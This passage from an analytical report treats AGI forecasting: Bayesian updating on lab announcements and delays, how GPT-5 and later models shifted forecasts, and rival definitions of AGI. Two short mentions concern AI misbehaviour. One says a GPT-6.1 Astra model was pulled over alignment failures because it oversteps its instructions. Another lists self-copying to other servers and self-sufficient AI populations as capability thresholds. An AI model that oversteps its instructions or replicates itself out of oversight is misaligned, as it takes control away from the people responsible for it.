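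*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) followed up with five case studies, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. It concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

### What zero successes can tell a forecaster

A standard way to turn a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

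(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any results come in. Because of the extra 1 and 2, the estimated probability is above zero even for something that has never happened.

Counting only the six expired claims that clearly failed, the rule gives 1/8, or 12.5%. A longer list with ten expired claims and no successes would give 1/12, or about 8%. If Amodei's 2023 claim counts as a success, the record is one success in seven claims, and the rule gives 2/9, or about 22%.

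Even the 12.5% estimate treats the six claims as independent, but Musk's three all depended on whether AI would surpass people by about 2025, so they were bound to fail more or less together. Counting each person once leaves four failures and raises the estimate to 1/6, or 17%. With so few cases, the estimate depends mostly on how one counts them.

A deeper problem is that we can't tell from this record whether AGI is close. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so the record will show only failures until it does. Suppose a company announces every January that AGI will arrive within the year, and in the eleventh year it does. Just before AGI arrives, the company's record is zero out of ten, and Laplace's rule gives the eleventh prediction a 1/12 chance of coming true. The record would be the same if AGI were a century away or impossible.

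The false claims do show how often people announce imminent AGI when it is not imminent, which is one of the two numbers a forecaster needs to judge a new announcement.

### How much one announcement should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an announcement that AGI is close if it is, divided by the probability of the same announcement if it isn't. Suppose a laboratory's leaders would claim that AGI was less than a year away 90% of the time if it was, and 45% of the time if it wasn't. The ratio would be 0.90/0.45, or 2.

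If a claim that AGI is imminent doubles the odds, the new probability comes from converting the earlier estimate to odds, multiplying by two and converting back. A 5% chance of AGI within the year means odds of 1 to 19. Doubling them gives 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%, so AGI within the year is still unlikely.

The ratio can't be much larger for people who often claim that AGI is close. They can make the claim at most 100% of the time when AGI is close, so a 45% false-alarm rate limits the ratio to about 2.2.

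Silence would be more informative in this example. The leaders would stay silent only 10% of the time if AGI were close, compared with 55% if it were not. That ratio of 0.18 lowers the 5% probability to about 1%. A denial from a company that usually talks up AGI, like Altman's in January 2025, deserves more attention than another enthusiastic interview.

Repeated claims from the same company shouldn't each count in full. Brockman, Mark Chen and Altman all said in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI was close to AGI. They work together, see the same results and benefit from the same share price, so after the first claim the other two add little evidence. Doubling the odds for each claim, as if they were independent, would raise a 5% probability to about 30%, which is too high.

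**Incentives** raise the false-alarm rate. Futurism observed that Altman's confidence about AGI suited his business, which needed ever more money and computing power. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing by 2027 and planning to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. It had also fallen behind Anthropic in annual revenue, with about $40 billion compared with Anthropic's $65 billion. An executive in that position has reason to say that AGI is months away whether or not it is. If the incentive made the claim equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the claim would carry no information about whether AGI was near.

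AI companies also have reasons not to exaggerate, since extravagant claims can attract regulators and disappoint customers. This may be why Altman tried to lower expectations in 2025. A speaker with a motive to exaggerate may still be right, but would probably have made the same claim even if it were false.

The usual reply is that people who make these claims have **inside knowledge**, and it has some merit. When Altman spoke to TIME, he had used Astra, which the public had not yet tried. Journalists watched 16 AI agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem and assemble a possible proof. Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". A week later Astra more than doubled the previous best score on ARC-AGI-3, so he did know about an advance that outsiders couldn't have measured yet.

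This knowledge helps more with claims about the near future. The gap between a claim made in August and a predicted arrival in December is no longer than the longest known release lag, so the speaker may already have seen the system or an early version of it. If leaders rarely make such specific claims without having a strong model, a likelihood ratio of 5 might be fair, which would raise a probability of 5% to 21%. For a claim about 2030, a lead of a few months over the public helps very little, and an insider is extrapolating from trends much as everyone else does.

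The ratio also has to be based on the same definition of AGI throughout. Altman's statement is strong evidence that OpenAI will call some system AGI soon, but much weaker evidence that the system will meet the charter's definition.

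## How much should a release or a delay change an AGI forecast?

A single release should usually change an AGI forecast only a little, and a delay should hardly change it unless the forecaster knows the cause. GPT-5 is a good test case because some people recorded their expectations before the launch and their conclusions afterwards. One careful forecaster cut his probability of early AGI by almost half in August 2025 and had restored it by April 2026.

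### What Greenblatt expected

In July 2025, when GPT-5 was expected within about three weeks, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*. He had earlier thought that progress might be very fast that year, because laboratories were still using little compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and could increase it quickly, and because OpenAI perhaps hadn't yet tried hard to apply RL to long programming jobs. The models of early 2025 had already made him doubt this. GPT-5 would be a further test, since OpenAI was rumoured to have trained it for practical software work.

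He predicted GPT-5's time horizon, as measured by METR. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, and horizons had recently been doubling every four months. GPT-5 was due four months after o3, so the trend implied three hours, which he lowered slightly to a median of 2.75. A horizon above six hours, two doublings beyond o3, would have meant the fast progress was real.

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. One reader pointed out that it would have been 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures, four minutes short of the forecast. METR later revised its tasks, which lengthened the measured horizons of both GPT-5 and o3, so the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to o3's is a fairer comparison. Greenblatt had expected a ratio of about 1.8. It was 1.5 in the first measurements and 1.8 in the revised ones.

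Greenblatt also noticed that GPT-5 could provide strong evidence of fast progress but only weak evidence of slow progress. A six-hour horizon would have been obvious, but the difference between two hours and three is hard to measure. Suppose someone gave AGI before 2029 a 25% chance, and thought there was a 10% chance of a huge jump that would raise this to 50%. If the jump doesn't happen, their estimate should fall only to about 22%, because they already thought the jump was unlikely.

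### His update after the launch

Greenblatt lowered his estimate by more than that. He wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AGI before 2029 now seemed "substantially less likely". He was forecasting AI that can do all AI research and development without people. At the start of 2025, he gave this about a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. He lowered these to 15% and 45%.

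His main reason was the pace of METR's time horizons. They had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer history, but the speed-up looked like a one-time gain from o3. He expected a doubling every 170 days from then on. For full automation by 2029, he thought AI would probably need to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. He gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he expected automating all of a laboratory's research engineering to take well over another year, and automating the rest of its research to take longer still.

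Going from 25% to 15% divides the odds by 1.9, while going from 50% to 45% divides them by only 1.2. So what he saw in 2025 was evidence against a sudden acceleration, but only slight evidence against AGI within eight years.

GPT-5 accounted for only part of even the larger change. When a reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, he replied in the comments on Redwood Research's blog that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The launch had simply prompted him to write up the year.

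### "Effectively proven wrong"

Others drew a much stronger conclusion. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official working on AI policy, wrote that the idea that AGI was imminent had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in The New York Times that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam", and that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote.

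In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 and that the model was only a small improvement on o3. But he also thought it was in line with the existing trend and much better than the original GPT-4. He quoted the AI safety video maker Rob Miles, who called GPT-5 "Not much of an update". Miles added that the trend was extreme enough to transform the world if it continued.

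I think this is right. To refute short timelines, GPT-5 would have had to do something that was very unlikely if AGI was near. Many people with short timelines had predicted an on-trend model. Zvi granted that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had in development. He also pointed out that Marcus expected AGI in about 8 to 15 years, which is not far off for something so important.

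Zvi compared Krishnan to someone in 1911 dismissing a 1906 warning of war between the great powers because no war had come. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that the warning has been disproved, but it can't show that the warning was sound, because anyone could use it to defend any forecast that hasn't come true yet.

Zvi quotes a different objection from a commentator called Prinz, who said that OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model when it could perhaps have waited four months and used the name for the unreleased reasoning model that had won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and programming. The reader who questioned Greenblatt's update similarly suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model possible, or to put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

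A product built for hundreds of millions of users, many of them not paying, is weak evidence of the most a laboratory can do. The olympiad model shows that OpenAI had something better, at least in mathematics. But the objection is limited, because OpenAI also sold an expensive Pro version of GPT-5 to people who wanted its best work, and that version wasn't far above the trend either.

GPT-4.5 was better evidence than GPT-5 for Marcus's claim about scaling. When critics told him that GPT-5 wasn't a scaled-up model, he replied that GPT-4.5 certainly was. GPT-4.5's disappointing results suggest that pretraining alone was giving weaker returns, but they are much less informative about the combination of pretraining and RL that laboratories were already using.

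### How forecasts moved afterwards

Wiblin (2026) writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that pessimism about AI peaked around October 2025. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that month, but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In between, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave it to do sizeable projects alone. Wiblin was finishing a video about why timelines were getting longer, which he now calls perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved any of the supposed obstacles, such as getting models to keep learning after training. General capability had been rising at the same fast rate.

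Greenblatt reversed his earlier update in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 26%, and gave 30% for a slightly weaker milestone. The increase to 26% multiplied the odds by 2.0, almost exactly cancelling the earlier update, which had divided them by 1.9.

He didn't do this because of one release either. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex had beaten his expectations, but he considered that only modest evidence, since some models are bound to do better than expected. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He had also watched AI complete programming jobs that would take a person months or years, provided the results were easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such jobs to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about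 20 times as long.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved the same way. Its members forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had decided that METR's horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August their forecasts had shortened slightly again.

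Over the same months, Metaculus forecasters seemed to be moving in the opposite direction. The table tracks their median forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The June and October 2026 figures are from Metaculus' list of AGI questions.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Wait from that date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | about 20 months |
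| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 24 months |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | about 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | about 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | about 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 10 months |

Between October 2025 and July 2026 the median date moved ten months later, but nine months had passed, so the expected wait hardly changed. A constant hazard rate produces this pattern, because the median date moves one day later for each day that passes without AGI. The dates alone could make forecasters seem steadily more pessimistic. The wait did lengthen by about four months between August and October 2025. GPT-5 may have caused that, but so could the general pessimism that autumn.

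The question also requires someone to devise, test and publicly announce the system, so its date can slip because nobody has run the tests. That kind of delay would not affect Kokotajlo's forecast about programmers.

The largest move in the forecasts came after GPT-6 Astra. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus' median for weakly general AI was almost a year earlier than it had been in July. Its median for the first general AI system, a harder standard, had moved from October 2032 to 8 November 2030. OpenAI had also published its mathematics manuscripts and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in that period, so Astra is the obvious explanation but may not be the only one.

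Whether Astra justified a change that large depends on what the forecaster thought AI still lacked. Astra was only a little above the trend in general capability. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, calling it "a meaningful step change" in how models cope with unfamiliar environments and how efficiently they learn. Anyone who had seen that ability as the main obstacle to AGI had good reason to change their forecast substantially.

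The October forecast placed a quarter of its probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters apparently thought an existing system might qualify, so part of the change may have come from how they read the rules.

### A market on GPT-5's effect

The Manifold market *Will GPT-5 make Manifold think very near-term AGI is more likely?* depended on another of the site's markets, about whether an AI would pass a demanding Turing test by the end of 2029. The creator would record the Turing test market's odds at the midnight before GPT-5's launch and again about a month later, at an undisclosed time to make cheating harder. If the odds had risen, even by a fraction of a percentage point, the GPT-5 market would resolve to yes.

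In May 2026, nine months after the launch, the creator still hadn't settled the market, and the price was 11%. The month in question was long over, so traders were now guessing how the creator would rule rather than forecasting GPT-5's effect. Evidently most of them thought the odds had not gone up.

We can't infer from the price how far the odds fell, because the market would settle as "no" whether they dropped from 60% to 59.9% or to 30%. With a fixed deadline, the odds should also drift down a little in any month without a breakthrough. Only about 4,100 units of play money were traded in total, so 11% was not a precise estimate.

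In a better market, traders would have predicted the size of the change. The market could also have compared the Turing test odds an hour before the launch with those a day after, so that other news had less time to affect them.

### What a delay reveals

How much a delay should change an AGI forecast depends on its cause. The table uses likelihood ratios to compare several observations about the next flagship model. **All percentages are invented for illustration.** The forecaster starts with a 20% chance of AGI within five years.

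| Observation | Its chance if AGI is within five years | Its chance if not | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release far above trend | 15% | 5% | 3 | 43% |
| Release on trend | 75% | 75% | 1 | 20% |
| Release well below trend | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Delay after poor training results | 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Delay because tests found a dangerous ability | 20% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
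| Delay for lack of chips | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| Delay, cause unknown | 65% | 70% | 0.93 | 19% |

The last row combines the three kinds of delay above it. Two of them are informative, but one suggests an earlier date for AGI and the other a later one, so a forecaster who knows only that the model is late has learned almost nothing about when AGI will arrive.

**Poor training results** are the best reason to expect slower progress, but they are mainly evidence about the method that failed. When newspapers reported Orion's troubles in late 2024, OpenAI had already released o1-preview, and capabilities soon rose faster than before. A forecaster who halved their odds of AGI because of Orion would have judged pretraining correctly but underestimated progress in the field as a whole. A ratio of 0.5 makes more sense if several laboratories get stuck at once, or if the laboratory in trouble has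 no other method.

How much a **safety hold** should change a forecast depends on what the tests found. The hold on GPT-6 Astra was a sign of greater capability, but Zvi writes in *AI #188* that OpenAI had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures. A model that oversteps its instructions might be more capable than the last one, but people can't leave it to work alone, which the charter's "highly autonomous" seems to require. I would put the ratio for a hold over alignment failures close to 1.

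Pauses in training postpone AGI, but some published forecasts deliberately leave them out. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its dates now assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. If a government stopped all frontier training for a year, those forecasts wouldn't need to change, but anyone using them to estimate the actual date would have to add the year.

**A shortage of chips** can even be a sign of success, since a laboratory may postpone a launch because it has more customers than it can serve. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although the world's AI computing capacity was tripling every year. Demand from users was probably growing even faster.

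A compute shortage lasting years would be different because it would limit training too. Greenblatt expects growth in compute to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investors' money reaches its limits, and thinks memory chips are already showing signs of strain. But a forecaster would see such a shortage in chip production figures well before it delayed a model.

### Measurements that deserve more weight

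Trend measurements should count for more than any one launch because they combine many models from several companies, but they still need regular updating. Greenblatt was most pessimistic just before the data improved. When he wrote about GPT-5, the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025. With the whole year's models included, he put the doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly 107 days.

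METR's horizons also need careful reading. Wiblin explains that, by METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate completes about a third of the tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never, so more attempts help only with the middle group. METR also compares the model with people who are new to the code, and someone who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time.

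Training compute is useful for forecasting because outsiders can often anticipate increases in it. Five months before Astra came out, Greenblatt's April update already allowed for a large increase in training compute during 2026, with large returns. A forecaster who had done the same would have been less surprised in September.

Independent evaluations can show where AI's abilities are uneven. Greenblatt gave AI two very large programming projects and judged that it did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a hard AI research problem where progress depended on good ideas, it did between a few days and a little over a week of useful work. Version numbers don't show this difference, which matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will do research alone.

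A simple model in the AI Futures Project's August update shows how much such measurements can matter to a forecast. It starts with how much AI speeds up programmers inside the leading laboratories. Kokotajlo's median estimate was a factor of 2, and he thought an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The model assumes that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially, and he estimated that it doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the model predicts an automated coder around May 2028.

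The present speed-up is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated a factor of about 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believes is too low. The forecast wait for an automated coder is 13 months if the starting factor is 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2. A good independent measurement of the speed-up could move the forecast by up to 20 months, which is longer than the interval between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

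## Has AGI already arrived, and if so, before which model?

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. Under the loosest definitions in use, it came before GPT-5, perhaps as early as 2023. Nobody has shown that any released model, including GPT-6 Astra, meets OpenAI's charter definition taken literally. The table lists the main standards and the first model claimed to meet each.

| Standard | First model claimed to meet it | Who makes the claim | When |
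|---|---|---|---|
| Broad competence across topics and tasks, despite many flaws | The large language models of 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, computer scientists | Before GPT-5 |
| At least as good as a well-educated teenager at short intellectual tasks | GPT-4 | Andy Matuschak, researcher | Before GPT-5 |
| Better than most people at most tasks | o1, or an earlier model | Vahid Kazemi, OpenAI employee | Before GPT-5 |
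| OpenAI's charter | Claude Opus 4.5 | Dean Ball, policy writer | Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 |
| Reasons, plans, pursues goals and can attempt most human tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 | A writer on the forum LessWrong | Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 |
| Personal judgement | GPT-6 Astra | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | At GPT-6 |
| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | None confirmed | – | Not yet |
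| Above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | None confirmed | – | Not yet |
| AI that could survive without people | None | – | Not yet |

### Claims from before GPT-5

In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that existing chatbots were already AGI. Earlier AI systems had each done one job, such as playing chess or labelling photographs. The new ones could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples, without further training. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that people still call the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later machines were far better.

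The comparison is imperfect because nobody has found a threshold for general intelligence as exact as the one for general-purpose computers, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. GPT-4 could discuss both law and plumbing, but METR found that it completed only half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes. Whether that counts as flawed general intelligence or something less depends on how the term is defined.

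In December 2024, a few days after the full release of o1, Kazemi wrote that OpenAI had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this clearer, which implies that an earlier model had qualified (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*). He conceded that OpenAI's models weren't better than every human at every task, but thought they were "better than most humans at most tasks".

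That is a much easier test than the charter's because most people have never learned to do most jobs. A model that writes mediocre Python beats most adults, who can't program at all, but an employer would compare it with programmers. Al-Sibai similarly objected that no AI could yet compete with human workers in any serious and general way. OpenAI evidently also used a stricter standard than Kazemi, since it made no AGI claim for GPT-5 eight months later.

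### Claims between GPT-5 and GPT-6

Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in early 2026. She pointed out that people do useful mental work that Opus 4.5 couldn't, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She also doubted that better prompts or surrounding software would close the gap, because AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

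Ball and Cotra both applied the charter's definition and still disagreed. The vending machine is weak evidence by itself, since a system can fail at one job and still outperform people at most others. Memory and learning are a better objection because almost every job that lasts longer than a few days requires them.

*AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post of February 2026, made the claim for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, which had both come out on 5 February. Its author, Gordon, listed what he would have expected of AGI in 2018:

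- It can think, including reasoning about things that are new to it.
- It can plan actions that nobody has thought of before.
- It can achieve goals, including intermediate goals that it sets itself.
- It is flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks.

He considered the first three hard to deny. On the fourth, he admitted that the models couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed the equipment around them and expected some progress in robotics to change that. He called the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the label, although it lacked a body and couldn't keep learning as people do.

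One commenter replied that Gordon used the models mainly for programming, the work they were best at, and that the models were much less competent at other tasks. Another argued that AGI can't have exceptions, so an AI is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can. This rule is testable, but under it a single awkward piece of software could delay AGI for years after AI had taken over most office work.

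Gordon said in the discussion that he hadn't tried to make a rigorous argument. He was alarmed and hoped that saying AGI had arrived would lead people to act on the risks. His post is therefore best read as a report from an experienced user, which has some value, but he didn't test the models against his list in a way others could repeat.

People tend to attach the claim that AGI has arrived to whichever model is newest. Kazemi wrote within days of o1's full release, Gordon about two weeks after Opus 4.6, and Brockman on the day Astra came out. Gordon allowed that the right moment might have been the release of Opus 4, GPT-5 or Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. So the date of a claim is a poor guide to when a model first had the abilities it describes.

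### Milestones that avoid the word

Cotra tries not to use the term AGI. She instead proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, which means AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To keep running, the systems would have to operate robots that repair power stations and data centres. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centres. In the long term, they would need to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

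The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI that could run a power station wouldn't meet it if people still ran all the power stations. Cotra sees this as an advantage, since she expects the companies that make AI and chips to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036.

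This milestone makes disagreements visible. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast crazy. The milestone is still somewhat imprecise, because she expects a period when a few people still work in an otherwise automated industry and nobody can tell whether they are replaceable. It is also a very demanding test of whether AGI will arrive before the next flagship model, because the robots and factories have to exist, while a new GPT needs only a data centre.

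A commenter on *AGI is Here* suggested nearer thresholds, including a remote worker that could replace a junior office employee, a junior AI researcher that a leading laboratory would hire, and a model that could copy itself to another server and earn enough to pay for its computing. The commenter thought all of these were out of reach while AI could do only about 12 hours' worth of human work before needing help. By these thresholds, AGI had not arrived before GPT-5 or by February 2026.

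### What OpenAI's leaders said about Astra

Brockman's claim at the launch of GPT-6 Astra was more cautious than "Welcome to the AGI era" suggests. Live Science reports that he imagined people asking, a couple of years from now, when AGI was created. He thought the answer would be around the time of the launch, and added, "I think it might be about this model." His statement that OpenAI had reached AGI was a personal opinion.

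The reporting dropped some of this caution. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company itself said Astra likely marked the start of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that the launch materials contained no such formal claim.

A few days earlier, by contrast, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) attributes the remark to an unnamed podcast, but that blog appears to be machine-written and cites The Guardian, so it is weak support for the detail. The remark fits Altman's habit of avoiding definitions, but not his forecast in TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Within about ten days, OpenAI's leaders had said that AGI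 was 80% complete, four months away and already achieved, and had called the term irrelevant.

OpenAI's own results don't settle whether Astra meets the charter's definition, but they give reasons for doubt. In the launch post, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and 53.6%. Benchmark designers choose hard tasks, so 41.4% doesn't mean that Astra fails at more than half of ordinary work. Human scores on the same tasks would help test the claim that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, but the post doesn't give any.

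Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who argued that GPT-5 showed the limits of scaling, has a standard that emphasises reliability. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet about what AI would be unable to do in 2029, with five tests:

- follow a film and say accurately what is happening in it
- read a novel and answer questions about its plot and characters reliably
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
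- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

AI had to pass three of the five tests for Musk to win. The kitchen test requires a robot, so a model like Astra can't pass it alone, but the other four need only software. Marcus's most persuasive point is about the word "reliably". A person who can do a job correctly nine times in ten often needs all ten results checked, and "highly autonomous" is supposed to exclude that supervision.

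### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize measured the same model, Astra, at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another, which it calls a provider adapter. Business Standard explains that the standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves.

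That matters a great deal in a game whose rules the player has to discover. If the model works out on its tenth move that touching a red square opens a door, then loses that reasoning, it may have to work it out again on its eleventh, and wasted actions lower the score.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Live Science reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to match real use more closely, and that neither change was specific to ARC-AGI-3. (Franzen, who had the launch materials in advance, gives 98.6% instead of 99.9%.)

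The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with its rivals, because all of them were tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% is arguably more relevant to whether AGI has arrived. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a test of their intelligence wouldn't erase that memory after each move. A claim that AGI exists is also about a whole system, which includes the harness.

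It is hard to know how much of the achievement is due to the model. Franzen notes that in August Nvidia reported scoring 100% on the benchmark's public games, across 25 environments and 183 levels, using its own software for organising agents. Developers can study public games in advance, so Nvidia's result isn't equivalent to the one ARC Prize reported for Astra, but it shows how far the surrounding software can raise a score.

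ARC Prize does not treat either of its scores as proof of AGI. Its games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and the same action always has the same effect. Most work isn't like that. Customers change their minds, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right. Astra's result is strong evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but not that they can do so when the rules are vague or keep changing.

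### The Metaculus test, requirement by requirement

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI requires one unified system to meet four criteria. The system must also be able to explain its answers and describe what it is doing in the game.

| Requirement | Relevant evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test like the one for the Loebner silver prize | In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests | A test under rules like the prize's; the contest last ran in 2019 |
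| Score at least 90% on Winogrande or similar puzzles, which require common sense to work out what a sentence refers to | GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 | A score from the same system that takes the other tests |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile | Evidence about the training data |
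| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 | A run on the actual game |

Leading models mostly lack documentation rather than ability. The SAT, a university entrance exam for American teenagers, is no longer difficult for models that solve research-level mathematics. But laboratories train their models on a large part of the web, which contains far more than ten SAT papers. A strict judge could reject every leading model on that ground, and no company has a commercial reason to train a new one just to meet the limit on SAT papers.

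Montezuma's Revenge is the most uncertain of the four. As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player has to explore without being told what to do. But it also requires well-timed jumps, which those games don't, and Astra may be too slow to control a character in real time.

A forecaster who cares only about ability could reasonably say that Astra, or even an earlier model, already meets this standard or comes close. The Metaculus median of September 2027, a year after Astra's release, makes more sense if it includes time for someone to run the tests and publish the results.

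"Weakly general" is a modest standard. Metaculus's harder question adds a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A score on a software benchmark can't meet the robot requirement.

### The Hendrycks definition, ability by ability

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of colleagues published a definition of AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human mental abilities, and made each worth 10 points.

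| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

(The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, the figure people usually quote.)

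By this definition, GPT-5 came well before AGI. Its zero for storing memories matters most, because a system that can't form lasting memories can't score above 90%, and Manifold's market requires 95%.

The total rose by 30 points in 877 days, or about 12.5 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 95% around August 2028. But that projection depends on progress in storing memories, for which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

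Astra would probably do much better than GPT-5. In OpenAI's longest test of finding details in a large text, it scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch post also describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier text when a programming session outgrows the amount of text it can handle at once.

People disagree about whether notes count as memory. Hendrycks and his colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. But a commenter on *AGI is Here* thought that models that update their own notes and work in groups might already have a weak form of continual learning. The distinction can matter to an employer, because someone who has to look up everything they learned last month will be slow at a job that depends on experience. If notes don't count, Astra's total is probably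 still below 90%.

The equal weights are harder to defend. A system that was deaf but otherwise brilliant would score below 95%, though it could do most office jobs. The definition also leaves out physical work, which the charter, read literally, includes. A model could therefore meet either definition first.

### Who can declare AGI with legal effect

For several years, Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI. That gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, or at least to threaten to.

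Al-Sibai wrote in December 2024 that OpenAI had removed AGI from the terms. That was premature. The Financial Times had reported only that OpenAI was discussing the change, and AGI was still in the new agreement that the two companies announced on 28 October 2025. Under that agreement, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration. Verification would have had these effects:

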